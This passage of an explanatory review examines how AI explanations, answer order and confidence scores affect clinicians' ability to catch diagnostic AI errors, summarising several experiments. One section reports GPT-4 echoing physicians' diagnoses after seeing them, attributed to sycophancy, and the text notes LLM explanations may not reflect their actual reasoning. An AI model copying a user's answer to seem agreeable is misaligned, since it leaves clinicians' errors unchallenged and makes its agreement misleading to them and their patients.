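*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps with written explanations. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students, mainly trained to read chest X-rays but not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays with an AI that suggested one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. They saw the suggestion alone for 20 images, with a heatmap for 20, with a short written explanation for 20, and with both for 20.

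Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays over all images. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with heatmaps and text together. They also liked text best, and thought the AI was on average 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with text, although the same model had made every prediction.

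Kayser and colleagues used three radiologists' grades of each explanation's factual correctness to examine when explanations help. Explanations were useful when they were sound and the AI's suggestion was right, or when they were poor and the suggestion was wrong. In those cases, participants were 4.5 to 7.1 points more accurate with both a heatmap and text than with any other display, including no explanation. When explanation quality and the AI's correctness didn't match, heatmaps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points.

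Text explanations misled participants most when the text was largely accurate but the diagnosis was wrong. In those cases, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. For example, a text can correctly describe the size and location of a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease.

Kayser and colleagues chose the images so that good and bad explanations were about equally common, so their averages don't show what would happen with a product. In general, explanations were much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If that is also true of a real system, explanations could help more than the overall result suggests.

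Another chest X-ray experiment in 2024 compared two kinds of visual explanation. Some of the 220 physicians saw boxes around the areas that supposedly supported the AI's diagnosis, and the rest saw an image of a typical case of the disease the AI suggested. When the AI was right, physicians with boxes made the correct diagnosis in 92.8% of cases, compared with 85.3% for those with example images. When the AI was wrong, both groups did badly. They were correct in only 23.6% and 26.1% of cases, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Boxes also led physicians to agree with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong. No group worked without explanations, so the experiment can't show that either kind is better than none.

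The choice of display may sometimes make no difference. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested 121 participants with three displays: the model's general performance, the contribution of each feature of the case, or similar examples. Participants caught 60% to 62% of infections with each display, compared with 10% with a clinical prediction rule, so nearly all of the benefit seems to have come from the AI's answer.

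### The same explanations for lay people and physicians

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu and colleagues compared four displays in two groups of people. One display showed only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other three added a heatmap, similar cases or text from an LLM. Half of the participants answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and the other half saw it first.

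The first group was 623 lay people, who decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12. The table shows how much the participants' accuracy changed with its help, in percentage points.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
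| With similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With LLM text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays rank in the same order in both columns, so those that made right advice more helpful also made wrong advice more harmful. This is what we would expect if explanations persuaded people without helping them tell right advice from wrong. Lay people even followed right predictions more often with poor LLM text than with poor heatmaps or poor sets of similar cases.

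Still, lay people with LLM text had the largest net gain, 7.7 points against 4.8 for the prediction alone. The AI was right five times as often as it was wrong, so following it more closely paid off. If the gains and losses in the table stayed the same, text would beat the bare prediction whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time:

4.8 × *a* > 6.5 × (1 − *a*), so *a* > 0.58

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy, 4.8 is the extra gain from text when the AI is right, and 6.5 is the extra loss when it is wrong. An explanation can therefore raise average accuracy while making people worse at oversight. In a trial that reports only average accuracy, such an explanation would look like a success.

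The second group, 153 primary care physicians, had a harder task. They saw photographs of skin diseases without patient history and typed in up to three diagnoses. Without help, they got the first diagnosis right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 points, and LLM text raised it by 17.7 points, the smallest gain of the four displays.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. They did in this sample, but only about 38 physicians used each display, so the 8.1-point difference between the prediction alone and LLM text could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.27). With the LLM text, physicians' confidence in their diagnoses matched their accuracy better than it did without AI, which could help them decide when to refer a patient to a dermatologist.

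### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

Xu and colleagues also conclude that the physicians were resilient to wrong predictions, because these hardly changed their accuracy with any of the displays. However, the physicians' accuracy could not have fallen far, since it started at 11.5%, compared with about 70% for lay people.

Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, or about 380 across all physicians. If physicians working unaided would also have gotten 11.5% of these images right, that is about 44 right answers, or 11 per display. When the AI was wrong, LLM text reduced lay people's right answers by roughly 30%. The same effect in physicians would mean about three fewer right answers in the whole LLM group, too few for the experiment to detect.

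Accuracy also doesn't capture every case in which a physician followed wrong advice. Suppose a patient has atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema. The physician first types "psoriasis", then switches to Lyme disease after seeing the AI's prediction. Both answers are wrong, so the physician's accuracy doesn't change.

To account for the difference in difficulty, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. A larger share were also "deferential", meaning they answered correctly only when the AI was right. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as evidence that clinical experience protects against wrong advice.

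The comparison is useful because both groups faced the same task, but the definition of "deferential" partly measures skill. Someone who ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each image correctly has about a 74% chance of misdiagnosing every image the AI got wrong, and so could count as deferential without having taken any advice. Less skilled people will end up in this category more often, and medical students are probably less skilled. Xu and colleagues adjusted for expertise in skin disease, but this may not fully remove the problem. Experience probably offers some protection, as it did against false marks on brain scans in Kim's experiment, but this study doesn't show that physicians can reliably ignore a persuasive wrong explanation.

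### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The best result for written explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave each of 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image per case. The radiologists typed their diagnoses rather than choosing from a list. One group had no AI, and the other three each saw a different type of GPT-4 output: an answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

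| GPT-4's output | First diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare answer | 75% | 5.0 | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

*The ranges separate wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation from those with an incorrect one. With step-by-step reasoning, every wrong diagnosis had an incorrect explanation.*

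Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Some of this gain must come from better advice, because GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when asked to reason step by step and 15 when not. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so one more correct answer in 20 could add up to 4.5 points to their accuracy.

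Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the quality of the advice in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with reasoning than with the bare answer. When they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare answer, and reasoning had no significant effect. GPT-4 was probably right on most of these cases, given how accurate the radiologists were, so we can learn little from them about catching errors.

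A further analysis adjusted for the time radiologists spent and for the length of GPT-4's output and of their own answers. With this adjustment, the gain from seeing GPT-4's reasoning fell from 12.2 to 4.6 points compared with no AI, and to 2.5 points compared with seeing its answer alone. If reasoning helps by making radiologists spend longer on a case, adjusting for time removes part of its benefit.

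The last column of the table matters most for oversight. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct an LLM's errors. The comparison with the list supports this, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with reasoning as with the bare answer. They followed right diagnoses slightly more often with reasoning (91% to 94%, compared with 81% to 90% for the bare answer). So reasoning's advantage over the bare answer seems to come from better advice and from radiologists accepting right advice more often. But GPT-4's reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis in only four cases, so a moderate effect on catching errors could have gone unnoticed.

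The result for the list is surprising, since doctors write such lists partly to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. In one of their cases, a woman had a melanoma of the eye that had spread to other organs. GPT-4's list began with metastatic carcinoma, a different type of cancer, and did not include melanoma. The brief notes under the other four entries mostly explained why each was less likely than the first, which may also have discouraged readers from reconsidering the diagnosis.

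The errors themselves may explain part of the difference. The list's first entry was wrong in seven cases, compared with four for reasoning, and some of the extra errors may have been near misses like this one. A radiologist would probably find it harder to reject metastatic carcinoma in a patient with widespread cancer than a wildly wrong diagnosis.

### Is checking the explanation easier than solving the case?

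Xu's physicians scored lowest with LLM text and Spitzer's radiologists scored highest with it, but neither result is precise enough to establish a conflict. Compared with the AI's answer alone, the text changed the physicians' accuracy by −8.1 points (95% confidence interval −20.7 to 4.4) and the radiologists' by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). Both intervals include a small benefit of, say, three points.

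If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that the radiologists could check more of what they read. An explanation helps most when checking it is much easier than solving the case. If an AI says that a bone is broken and marks the fracture line, a doctor who had overlooked the line may see it in seconds. If it says that a rash is pityriasis rosea because the patches are oval and scaly, the doctor can confirm that they are, but must also know which other rashes look like that to judge the diagnosis. Checking that explanation takes almost as much knowledge as making the diagnosis. Xu's physicians, who were right 11.5% of the time unaided, often lacked that knowledge, as did the lay people. In Zewe's article, Xu says that a clinician checks the AI against a diagnosis already in mind, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion.

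Explanations need to be easy to check, but they also need to look different when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and its explanations look sound in 90% of the cases where it is right. If they also look sound in 90% of the cases where it is wrong, then seeing a sound-looking explanation leaves the chance that the AI is right at 80%. If they look sound less often when it is wrong, seeing one raises that chance.

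| Wrong answers with a sound-looking explanation | Chance the AI is right if the explanation looks sound | Chance the AI is right if it looks flawed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 82% | 67% |
| 30% | 92% | 36% |

In the first row, reading the explanation barely helps a clinician judge whether the AI is right. A sound explanation raises the chance that the AI is right only from 80% to 82%, and even with a flawed one, the AI is still more likely right than wrong. In the second row, a flawed explanation is a good reason to override the AI.

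Text that an LLM writes to support a given diagnosis probably belongs nearer the first row, because an LLM can write something in support of most plausible diagnoses. Xu and colleagues describe an unusual but harmless mole that the AI had called a melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other, a standard warning sign of melanoma. It did not mention the features that made the mole more likely to be harmless, and its instructions hadn't asked for them.

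The step-by-step reasoning in Spitzer's experiment should have been better in this respect, because GPT-4 produced the diagnosis and the reasons together. But in the published example, the text opens with the diagnosis and then lists supporting findings, many repeated from the case description. A clinician can quickly check that the patient had masses in her liver, but that doesn't show whether they came from a melanoma or another cancer. Spitzer and colleagues also acknowledge research showing that an LLM's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision.

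Both experiments used 2024 versions of GPT-4, which are now well out of date. Newer models make fewer diagnostic errors, but they also write more convincingly, and their remaining errors may be harder to spot. It isn't clear whether readers can use the newer models' explanations to better judge when the models are wrong.

### Should explanations be compulsory?

One argument for requiring explanations is that they can expose a model that has learned the wrong thing. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. A closer look at the model revealed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. Its predictions could therefore be wrong if a hospital changed its arrangements for religious visits.

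This is a good argument for giving explanations to the people who test a model before a hospital uses it. They can look at hundreds of cases and ask why bone density or priests keep turning up. This is not always easy even for them, because *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns that the main features behind right and wrong predictions may overlap. Patterns are harder to notice for a clinician at the bedside, who sees one explanation at a time and has to decide about one patient.

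Another argument for explanations is that they reduce underreliance. In several of these experiments, they made people more willing to accept correct advice. If the AI is very accurate, this benefit could outweigh the harm from errors that explanations cause people to miss, as it did for the lay participants in Xu's experiment. But a hospital that adopts explanations for this reason should not also count them as a safeguard against the AI's errors.

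The main argument against requiring explanations is that few researchers have tested whether they make care safer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found 33 studies that measured whether clinicians could understand the explanations, and 25 of these reported a benefit. Only six studies measured safety. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies. Two of them showed explanations to users, but neither checked whether the users understood the explanations or decided differently because of them.

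Explanations also take time. Kayser's participants spent 36.0 seconds on an X-ray with the AI's suggestion alone and 43.1 seconds with a heatmap and text. Over 100 X-rays, the difference adds up to about 12 minutes, which a clinician might better spend rechecking the doubtful images.

Some clinicians may not want an account of the model's workings. *CheXplain* (2020), which describes the design of a prototype for chest X-rays, found that physicians who had ordered an X-ray often wanted "justification", meaning information from outside the image that supports the AI's result. It recommended more explanation for radiologists, who analyse the image, and more justification for the physicians who use the result. For a suggested pneumonia, justification might be a raised white cell count or an earlier X-ray without the shadow. Such evidence is more useful for oversight than a heatmap because it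 doesn't come from the AI's reading of the image and can contradict it. But software may show only the evidence that agrees with the AI, as Xu's similar cases did.

The heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment would have satisfied a rule that simply required "an explanation". It would make more sense to require evidence that the explanation works. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review, calls for studies that compare a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. Such studies would need to include enough cases in which the AI is wrong and report those cases separately. Otherwise, a display that makes clinicians agree with everything could score best whenever the AI is accurate.

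## Does it matter whether the clinician or the AI answers first?

An AI's explanation usually appears with its answer, so clinicians already know the AI's conclusion when they read its reasons. Designers can change this by hiding the answer until the clinician has recorded their own, which doesn't require changing the AI itself.

The main argument for having the clinician answer first is that it guards against anchoring. A doctor who has typed "pulmonary embolism" before the AI suggests pneumonia has her own view to weigh against the suggestion. If she had seen "pneumonia" first, she might have looked only for signs of it and never disagreed with the AI. Recording her initial answer lets her see the disagreement and helps the hospital measure how often the tool changes doctors' minds.

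People also anchor on their own answers. Psychologists have found that people are reluctant to reverse a decision and regret reversals more even when the outcome improves. In the datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians lost more accuracy by keeping their own wrong answers than by giving up right ones. Having the clinician answer first may therefore replace anchoring on the AI's answer with anchoring on the clinician's own.

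### Cognitive forcing

Hospitals used cognitive forcing, for example in checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", before they had AI advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice in an online experiment with 199 lay people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

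Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them answer first, wait through 30 seconds of simulated image processing, or click a button to see the advice.

When the AI was wrong, people with immediate advice chose its wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing design. Forcing raised the share who chose the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's errors.

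Yet accuracy across all meals was almost the same, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. Participants corrected more of the AI's wrong advice with forcing, but these averages imply that they also rejected more of its right advice, which lowered accuracy on the meals the AI got right from about 72% to 67%. If those rates held for other systems, forcing would reduce average accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time.

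The differences among the three designs could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than the other two. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They generally handled the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from forcing, but they liked it less than immediate advice.

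### Radiologists who had already finished reading

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) was an early test with specialists of whether the order matters. Nineteen veterinary radiologists decided which of 33 findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The AI estimated the probability of each finding and put a red triangle beside any rated 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this information from the start, while the other eight saw it after giving their own answers, which they could then revise.

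| | AI-first | Clinician-first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*The two accuracy rows cover only findings on which radiologists were expected to agree, where the correct answer is more certain.*

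The AI-first group followed the AI more closely, whether it was right or wrong. Taken at face value, the accuracy figures suggest that AI-first is better whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, but they are very uncertain because there were so few radiologists. Across all findings, the AI-first group scored 91%, the clinician-first group 90%, and the AI alone 94%.

The best evidence of anchoring comes from findings near the 60% cut-off. A finding that the AI rates at 58% is almost as likely to be real as one it rates at 62%, but only the second gets a triangle. The AI-first group reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, while the clinician-first group reported 25% and 40%. The clinician-first group had made nearly all of its decisions before any triangle appeared, so its 15-point rise mostly reflects real differences between the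 findings. The AI-first group's rise was 13 points larger, probably because of the triangle.

This anchoring was weaker for findings that need immediate treatment. When the AI flagged one of these, the AI-first group reported it 67% of the time and the clinician-first group 65%. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Perhaps the radiologists looked harder when more was at stake, but Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the main results.

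The clinician-first group made little use of the AI, revising only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. Seeing the disagreement didn't lead them to seek a colleague's opinion more often either. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% in the AI-first group, a difference that could be due to chance. Answering first didn't measurably slow them down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but the clinician-first group felt that the AI saved them less time.

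Pesapane's radiologists, who read mammograms with planted errors, likewise followed wrong suggestions only slightly less often after a first reading of their own.

### Order and deference in dermatology

Xu and colleagues tested both orders in their skin experiments, and every participant answered twice. Clinician-first participants gave their second answer after seeing the AI's prediction, and AI-first participants gave theirs with the prediction hidden.

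Final accuracy did not differ detectably between the two orders. Physicians who answered first were 2.0 percentage points less accurate than those who saw the AI first (95% confidence interval from 9.1 points less to 5.0 more). Lay people who answered first were 0.5 points more accurate (1.7 less to 2.6 more). These results rule out a large effect on average accuracy for lay people, but a moderate effect for physicians remains possible.

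The two orders did seem to differ in the share of "deferential" participants, those who were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who saw LLM text, this share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI answered first. Xu and colleagues call the greater deference in the AI-first order "clear evidence" for clinician-first designs.

That conclusion is too strong, because only about 19 physicians used each combination of order and display, so a 19-point difference amounts to roughly four people. After adjustment for the physicians' backgrounds, the difference was 12 points and could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). For physicians who saw the prediction without an explanation, the difference was close to zero. The result is consistent with persuasive text being more dangerous when it comes first, but confirming this would require a much larger group of physicians.

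The AI-first participants could also reconsider their answers after the prediction disappeared, but their average accuracy changed by only 2.3 points for physicians and 0.2 for lay people. Asking people to reconsider after they have seen the AI's answer is probably a poor substitute for asking them to answer before they see it.

### A system that compares both opinions

In the experiments above, participants had to reconcile their answers with the AI's on their own. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that does some of this for them. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case, list where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and comment on each diagnosis. The physician could then discuss the case with GPT-4.

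Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. As in Qazi's trial, they earned points for possible diagnoses, supporting and opposing findings, a final diagnosis and next steps. Two physicians graded every answer out of 19 points without knowing which group it came from.

The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the system and saw its five diagnoses and seven next steps before answering. They could then ask for the comparison. The 43 in the clinician-first group answered using ordinary references such as Google and the medical site UpToDate. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis and the comparison, and kept or revised their answers.

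| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians, clinician-first | 82% |
| Physicians, AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the clinician-first group's initial answers, as there was no separate group without AI. Some of that group's improvement could therefore come from taking a second look at the case. Both groups still scored clearly above 75%. The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the clinician-first group, but this difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points.

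Physicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI answered first. These are the parts of the answer that would most directly affect a patient. They were worth four points, so the gap is about a third of a point per case. The interval understates the uncertainty because the analysis treated cases as independent, although each physician completed about four.

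This result provides little evidence about oversight. GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, so a physician could have gained points just by copying its answers. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in its output, so their trial cannot measure automation bias or show which order would help physicians catch a mistake. In one anecdote, a physician did notice that the system had described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F as having a fever.

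These physicians were much more willing to change their answers than the veterinary radiologists. Fourteen physicians in the clinician-first group wrote nothing to the AI beyond the required input, yet all 14 changed something after reading its analysis. The system required them to decide whether to revise and gave them reasons to do so. The task probably also made them more willing to revise, since adding a diagnosis to a list is easier than reversing a yes-or-no judgement. In the clinician-first group, the AI's advice raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

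Answering first did not put these physicians off either. In the clinician-first group, 95% said they would use the tool in their daily work, compared with 96% in the AI-first group. Physicians who volunteer for an AI study may be unusually keen on AI, but the result suggests that the dislike seen in earlier experiments is avoidable. Answering first took longer, at an average of 688 seconds per case compared with 631. Without the six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the clinician-first average was 723 seconds, about a minute and a half longer than the AI-first average.

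Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement over 75%. They used the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to ordinary GPT-4 made almost no difference. But Goh's physicians had less experience with AI and had to write their own prompts, whereas Everett's were told to paste in the whole case. Getting a full answer from GPT-4 on every case may explain much of the gain. The AI-first group did at least as well even though the comparison was optional for them, which also suggests that it wasn't essential.

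### When the AI anchors on the clinician

Having clinicians answer first also caused a problem in Everett's trial. The physicians pasted in their answers along with the case, so GPT-4 had them before it wrote its "independent" analysis. GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case before considering their answers, but it apparently didn't always do so.

Everett and colleagues checked this in 58 cases, 29 from each group, all based on two of the six patients. When GPT-4 had seen the physician's answers, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. They then compared the same physicians' diagnoses with lists GPT-4 had written for the AI-first group without seeing any physician's answer, and only 3% of these lists included all three. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

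Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users, which may come from training on human ratings that reward agreement. The sample is small, and they decided on this analysis only after noticing the pattern in transcripts. But the difference between 48% and 3% is very large, and the two groups of cases covered the same patients.

We can't tell from the overlap how much worse GPT-4's advice became. GPT-4 listed five diagnoses, so it could include the physician's three and still have room for two others. It matters more whether GPT-4 dropped a correct diagnosis or ranked the physician's preferred diagnosis higher than it otherwise would have. Either could help explain why the clinician-first group did worse on the final diagnosis, but the overlap figures don't show whether either happened.

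Even if the AI's average accuracy stays the same, copying makes its agreement less informative. Suppose a clinician is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and an AI on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. Now suppose that the AI instead repeats the clinician's answer half of the time. Over 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Independent AI | AI that copies half of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
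| Clinician's errors that the AI contradicts | 180 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| Cases in which both agree | 740 | 870 |
| Cases in which both agree and are wrong | 20 | 110 |

When the clinician and the independent AI agree, their answer is wrong less than 3% of the time, compared with about 13% for the AI that copies. The clinician is likely to feel equally reassured in both cases. The copying AI also leaves more than half of the clinician's errors unchallenged, although catching them is the main reason to ask for a second opinion.

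### Keeping the two opinions independent

The simplest remedy is to run the AI without the clinician's opinion, store its answer, and reveal it only after the clinician has recorded their own. Both then answer independently, as two human readers do in some screening programmes. This is safer than telling an LLM to ignore an opinion it has already read. An AI that receives only the image, like the one in Fogliato's experiment, cannot be influenced by the radiologist's opinion.

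Keeping the AI's answer independent of the clinician's is harder when the AI reads the patient's notes. Everett's cases contained the history, examination findings and test results, but real notes often include the clinician's suspected diagnosis. A designer could withhold those passages, but this might also remove facts the AI needs.

A model that compares the two answers has to see both, so it may still favor the clinician's answer. The system should therefore also show the AI's original answer, unedited. Another option is to ask the AI for something it can't copy from the clinician. The researchers in Zewe's article suggest that users give a diagnosis first and that the AI then point out other conditions to consider. This would suit a clinician who has settled on one diagnosis too early, but it would be less helpful to one who needs to know whether that diagnosis is right.

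Order probably matters most when clinicians can form a useful opinion but aren't sure of it. In Fogliato's experiment, the AI-first group reported 73% of the flagged findings that radiologists tend to disagree about, compared with 64% in the clinician-first group. The groups barely differed on the other findings. Xu's physicians, by contrast, were so rarely right without help that their first answers gave them little to check the AI against.

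If the AI is usually right and its errors do little harm, showing its answer first may give slightly better results for less effort. Having the clinician answer first makes more sense when the AI makes serious errors that a clinician could catch. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, though the software would have to predict which cases those are. *From Confidence to Checking* (Farahmandazad and Yoo, 2026) proposes an experiment on how cognitive forcing and explanations affect clinicians when they disagree with the AI.

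Fogliato and colleagues suggest keeping the AI-first order but asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with the AI on a critical finding. As with any rule that requires clinicians to justify an override, a tired radiologist could avoid the extra work by agreeing with a wrong flag. Radiologists could instead be asked for a reason whenever their final answer differs from their own first one, so that the extra work comes from changing their mind. But they would have to record an answer before seeing the AI's, and the rule might make them even less willing to accept a correction.

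## Should the system show its doubt, or stay silent when unsure?

If software can predict when the AI will be wrong, designers can show that prediction beside the AI's answer, as a percentage or a coloured light, so that the clinician knows when to look harder. Or they can withhold doubtful answers, so that a wrong one can't mislead anyone. Both are simpler than using the prediction to decide when to apply cognitive forcing. One trial found that physicians reasoned better with a warning light, but percentages have had mixed results, and withholding answers seems to make clinicians miss treatments that patients need.

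### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. For example, about 80% of the outputs marked 80% should be right. Developers can check this by grouping past outputs by score and calculating the share that were right in each group.

A calibrated confidence score can still be useless, as can trust that matches only a tool's average accuracy. If an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases and gives every answer a score of 80%, the clinician can't tell where the 20 errors are. Suppose it instead gives 75 answers a score of 89% and is right on 67 of them, and gives the other 25 a score of 52% and is right on 13. Its overall accuracy is the same, but the clinician now knows that 12 of the 20 errors are among the 25 low-scoring answers.

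An LLM's confident wording is not a calibrated score. An LLM may write "this is a classic presentation of pulmonary embolism" whether the case is a textbook one or the diagnosis is a poor guess, and nobody has counted how often such sentences are right. Sánchez suggests that fluent, confident language could make automation bias more likely, though no study in the review tested this directly. A designer can have the LLM add a percentage, but the LLM generates that number the same way as the rest of its text, so the developer still has to check it against past cases. Li and Steyvers (2026) note in *Learning to Trust* that LLMs and other neural networks are prone to overconfidence. A stated 90% might correspond to an accuracy of, say, 75%.

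### Do people use the score well?

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant with help from an AI that was right 81% of the time. Low confidence scores made the clinicians trust the AI less, agree with it less and take longer, which is roughly the intended effect. High scores raised their trust but also led to overreliance, which lowered their accuracy.

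Some of this risk remains even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. Of 1,000 outputs marked 95%, 50 are wrong, and the score gives clinicians a reason not to check them.

Showing an uncertainty score doesn't always make people cautious enough. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with the score displayed and still agreed with the AI in 12 of the 30 responses (40%) where it was wrong. That percentage is very rough because only five experts took part.

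Expressing doubt in words may only make people accept fewer of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate. It also describes earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, in which showing the AI's confidence did not improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. Such overlap seriously limits what any display of doubt can achieve. In the example above, the AI is right on 52% of the doubtful cases, so a clinician who would be right on only 45% of them does worse by taking over, however clear the warning.

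Other evidence supports showing confidence scores. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a medical study by Tschandl and colleagues as showing that clinicians diagnose more accurately when the AI's advice comes with a confidence score. Scores probably help most when the clinician and the AI find different cases difficult.

### Can people learn what a score is worth?

If an AI is always overconfident, clinicians could in principle learn to discount its scores. Li and Steyvers tested whether 200 lay people could do this in a very simple task. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw a cloud of moving dots for one second, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out if their judgement was correct. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.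 The AI was right half the time.

| Type of confidence score | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI is wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers modelled how participants turned the AI's reported confidence, *c*, into their own belief that it was right, *v*:

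log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to changes in the score. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the score at face value. Participants started with an average *b* of 0.60 and *w* of 0.69, so they took a score of 50% to mean the AI was about 65% likely to be right. By the end, those with the overconfident AI had an average *b* of −1.9 and took the same score to mean it was about 13% likely to be right.

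Participants found the reversed score much harder to use. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of those who saw it still judged no more than 60% of the answers correctly, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. So people can apparently correct for a score that is consistently too high or too low, but many can't correct for a reversed one.

Clinicians would have a harder time than these participants. The scores in the experiment were so informative that someone who interpreted them perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. The participants also got feedback within seconds, while a doctor who sends a patient home may never hear whether the diagnosis was right. A hospital could supply some of this feedback, for example by showing clinicians each month how many of the outputs marked 90% confident proved correct. It would need to do so again after every software update,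 because if a developer fixes an overconfident score, clinicians who have learned to discount it will start to reject good advice.

### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

The most encouraging result comes from Qazi and colleagues' second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

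One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets at the top of the panel, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. Beside each recommendation, this group also saw a rating of it, with a red, orange or green light.

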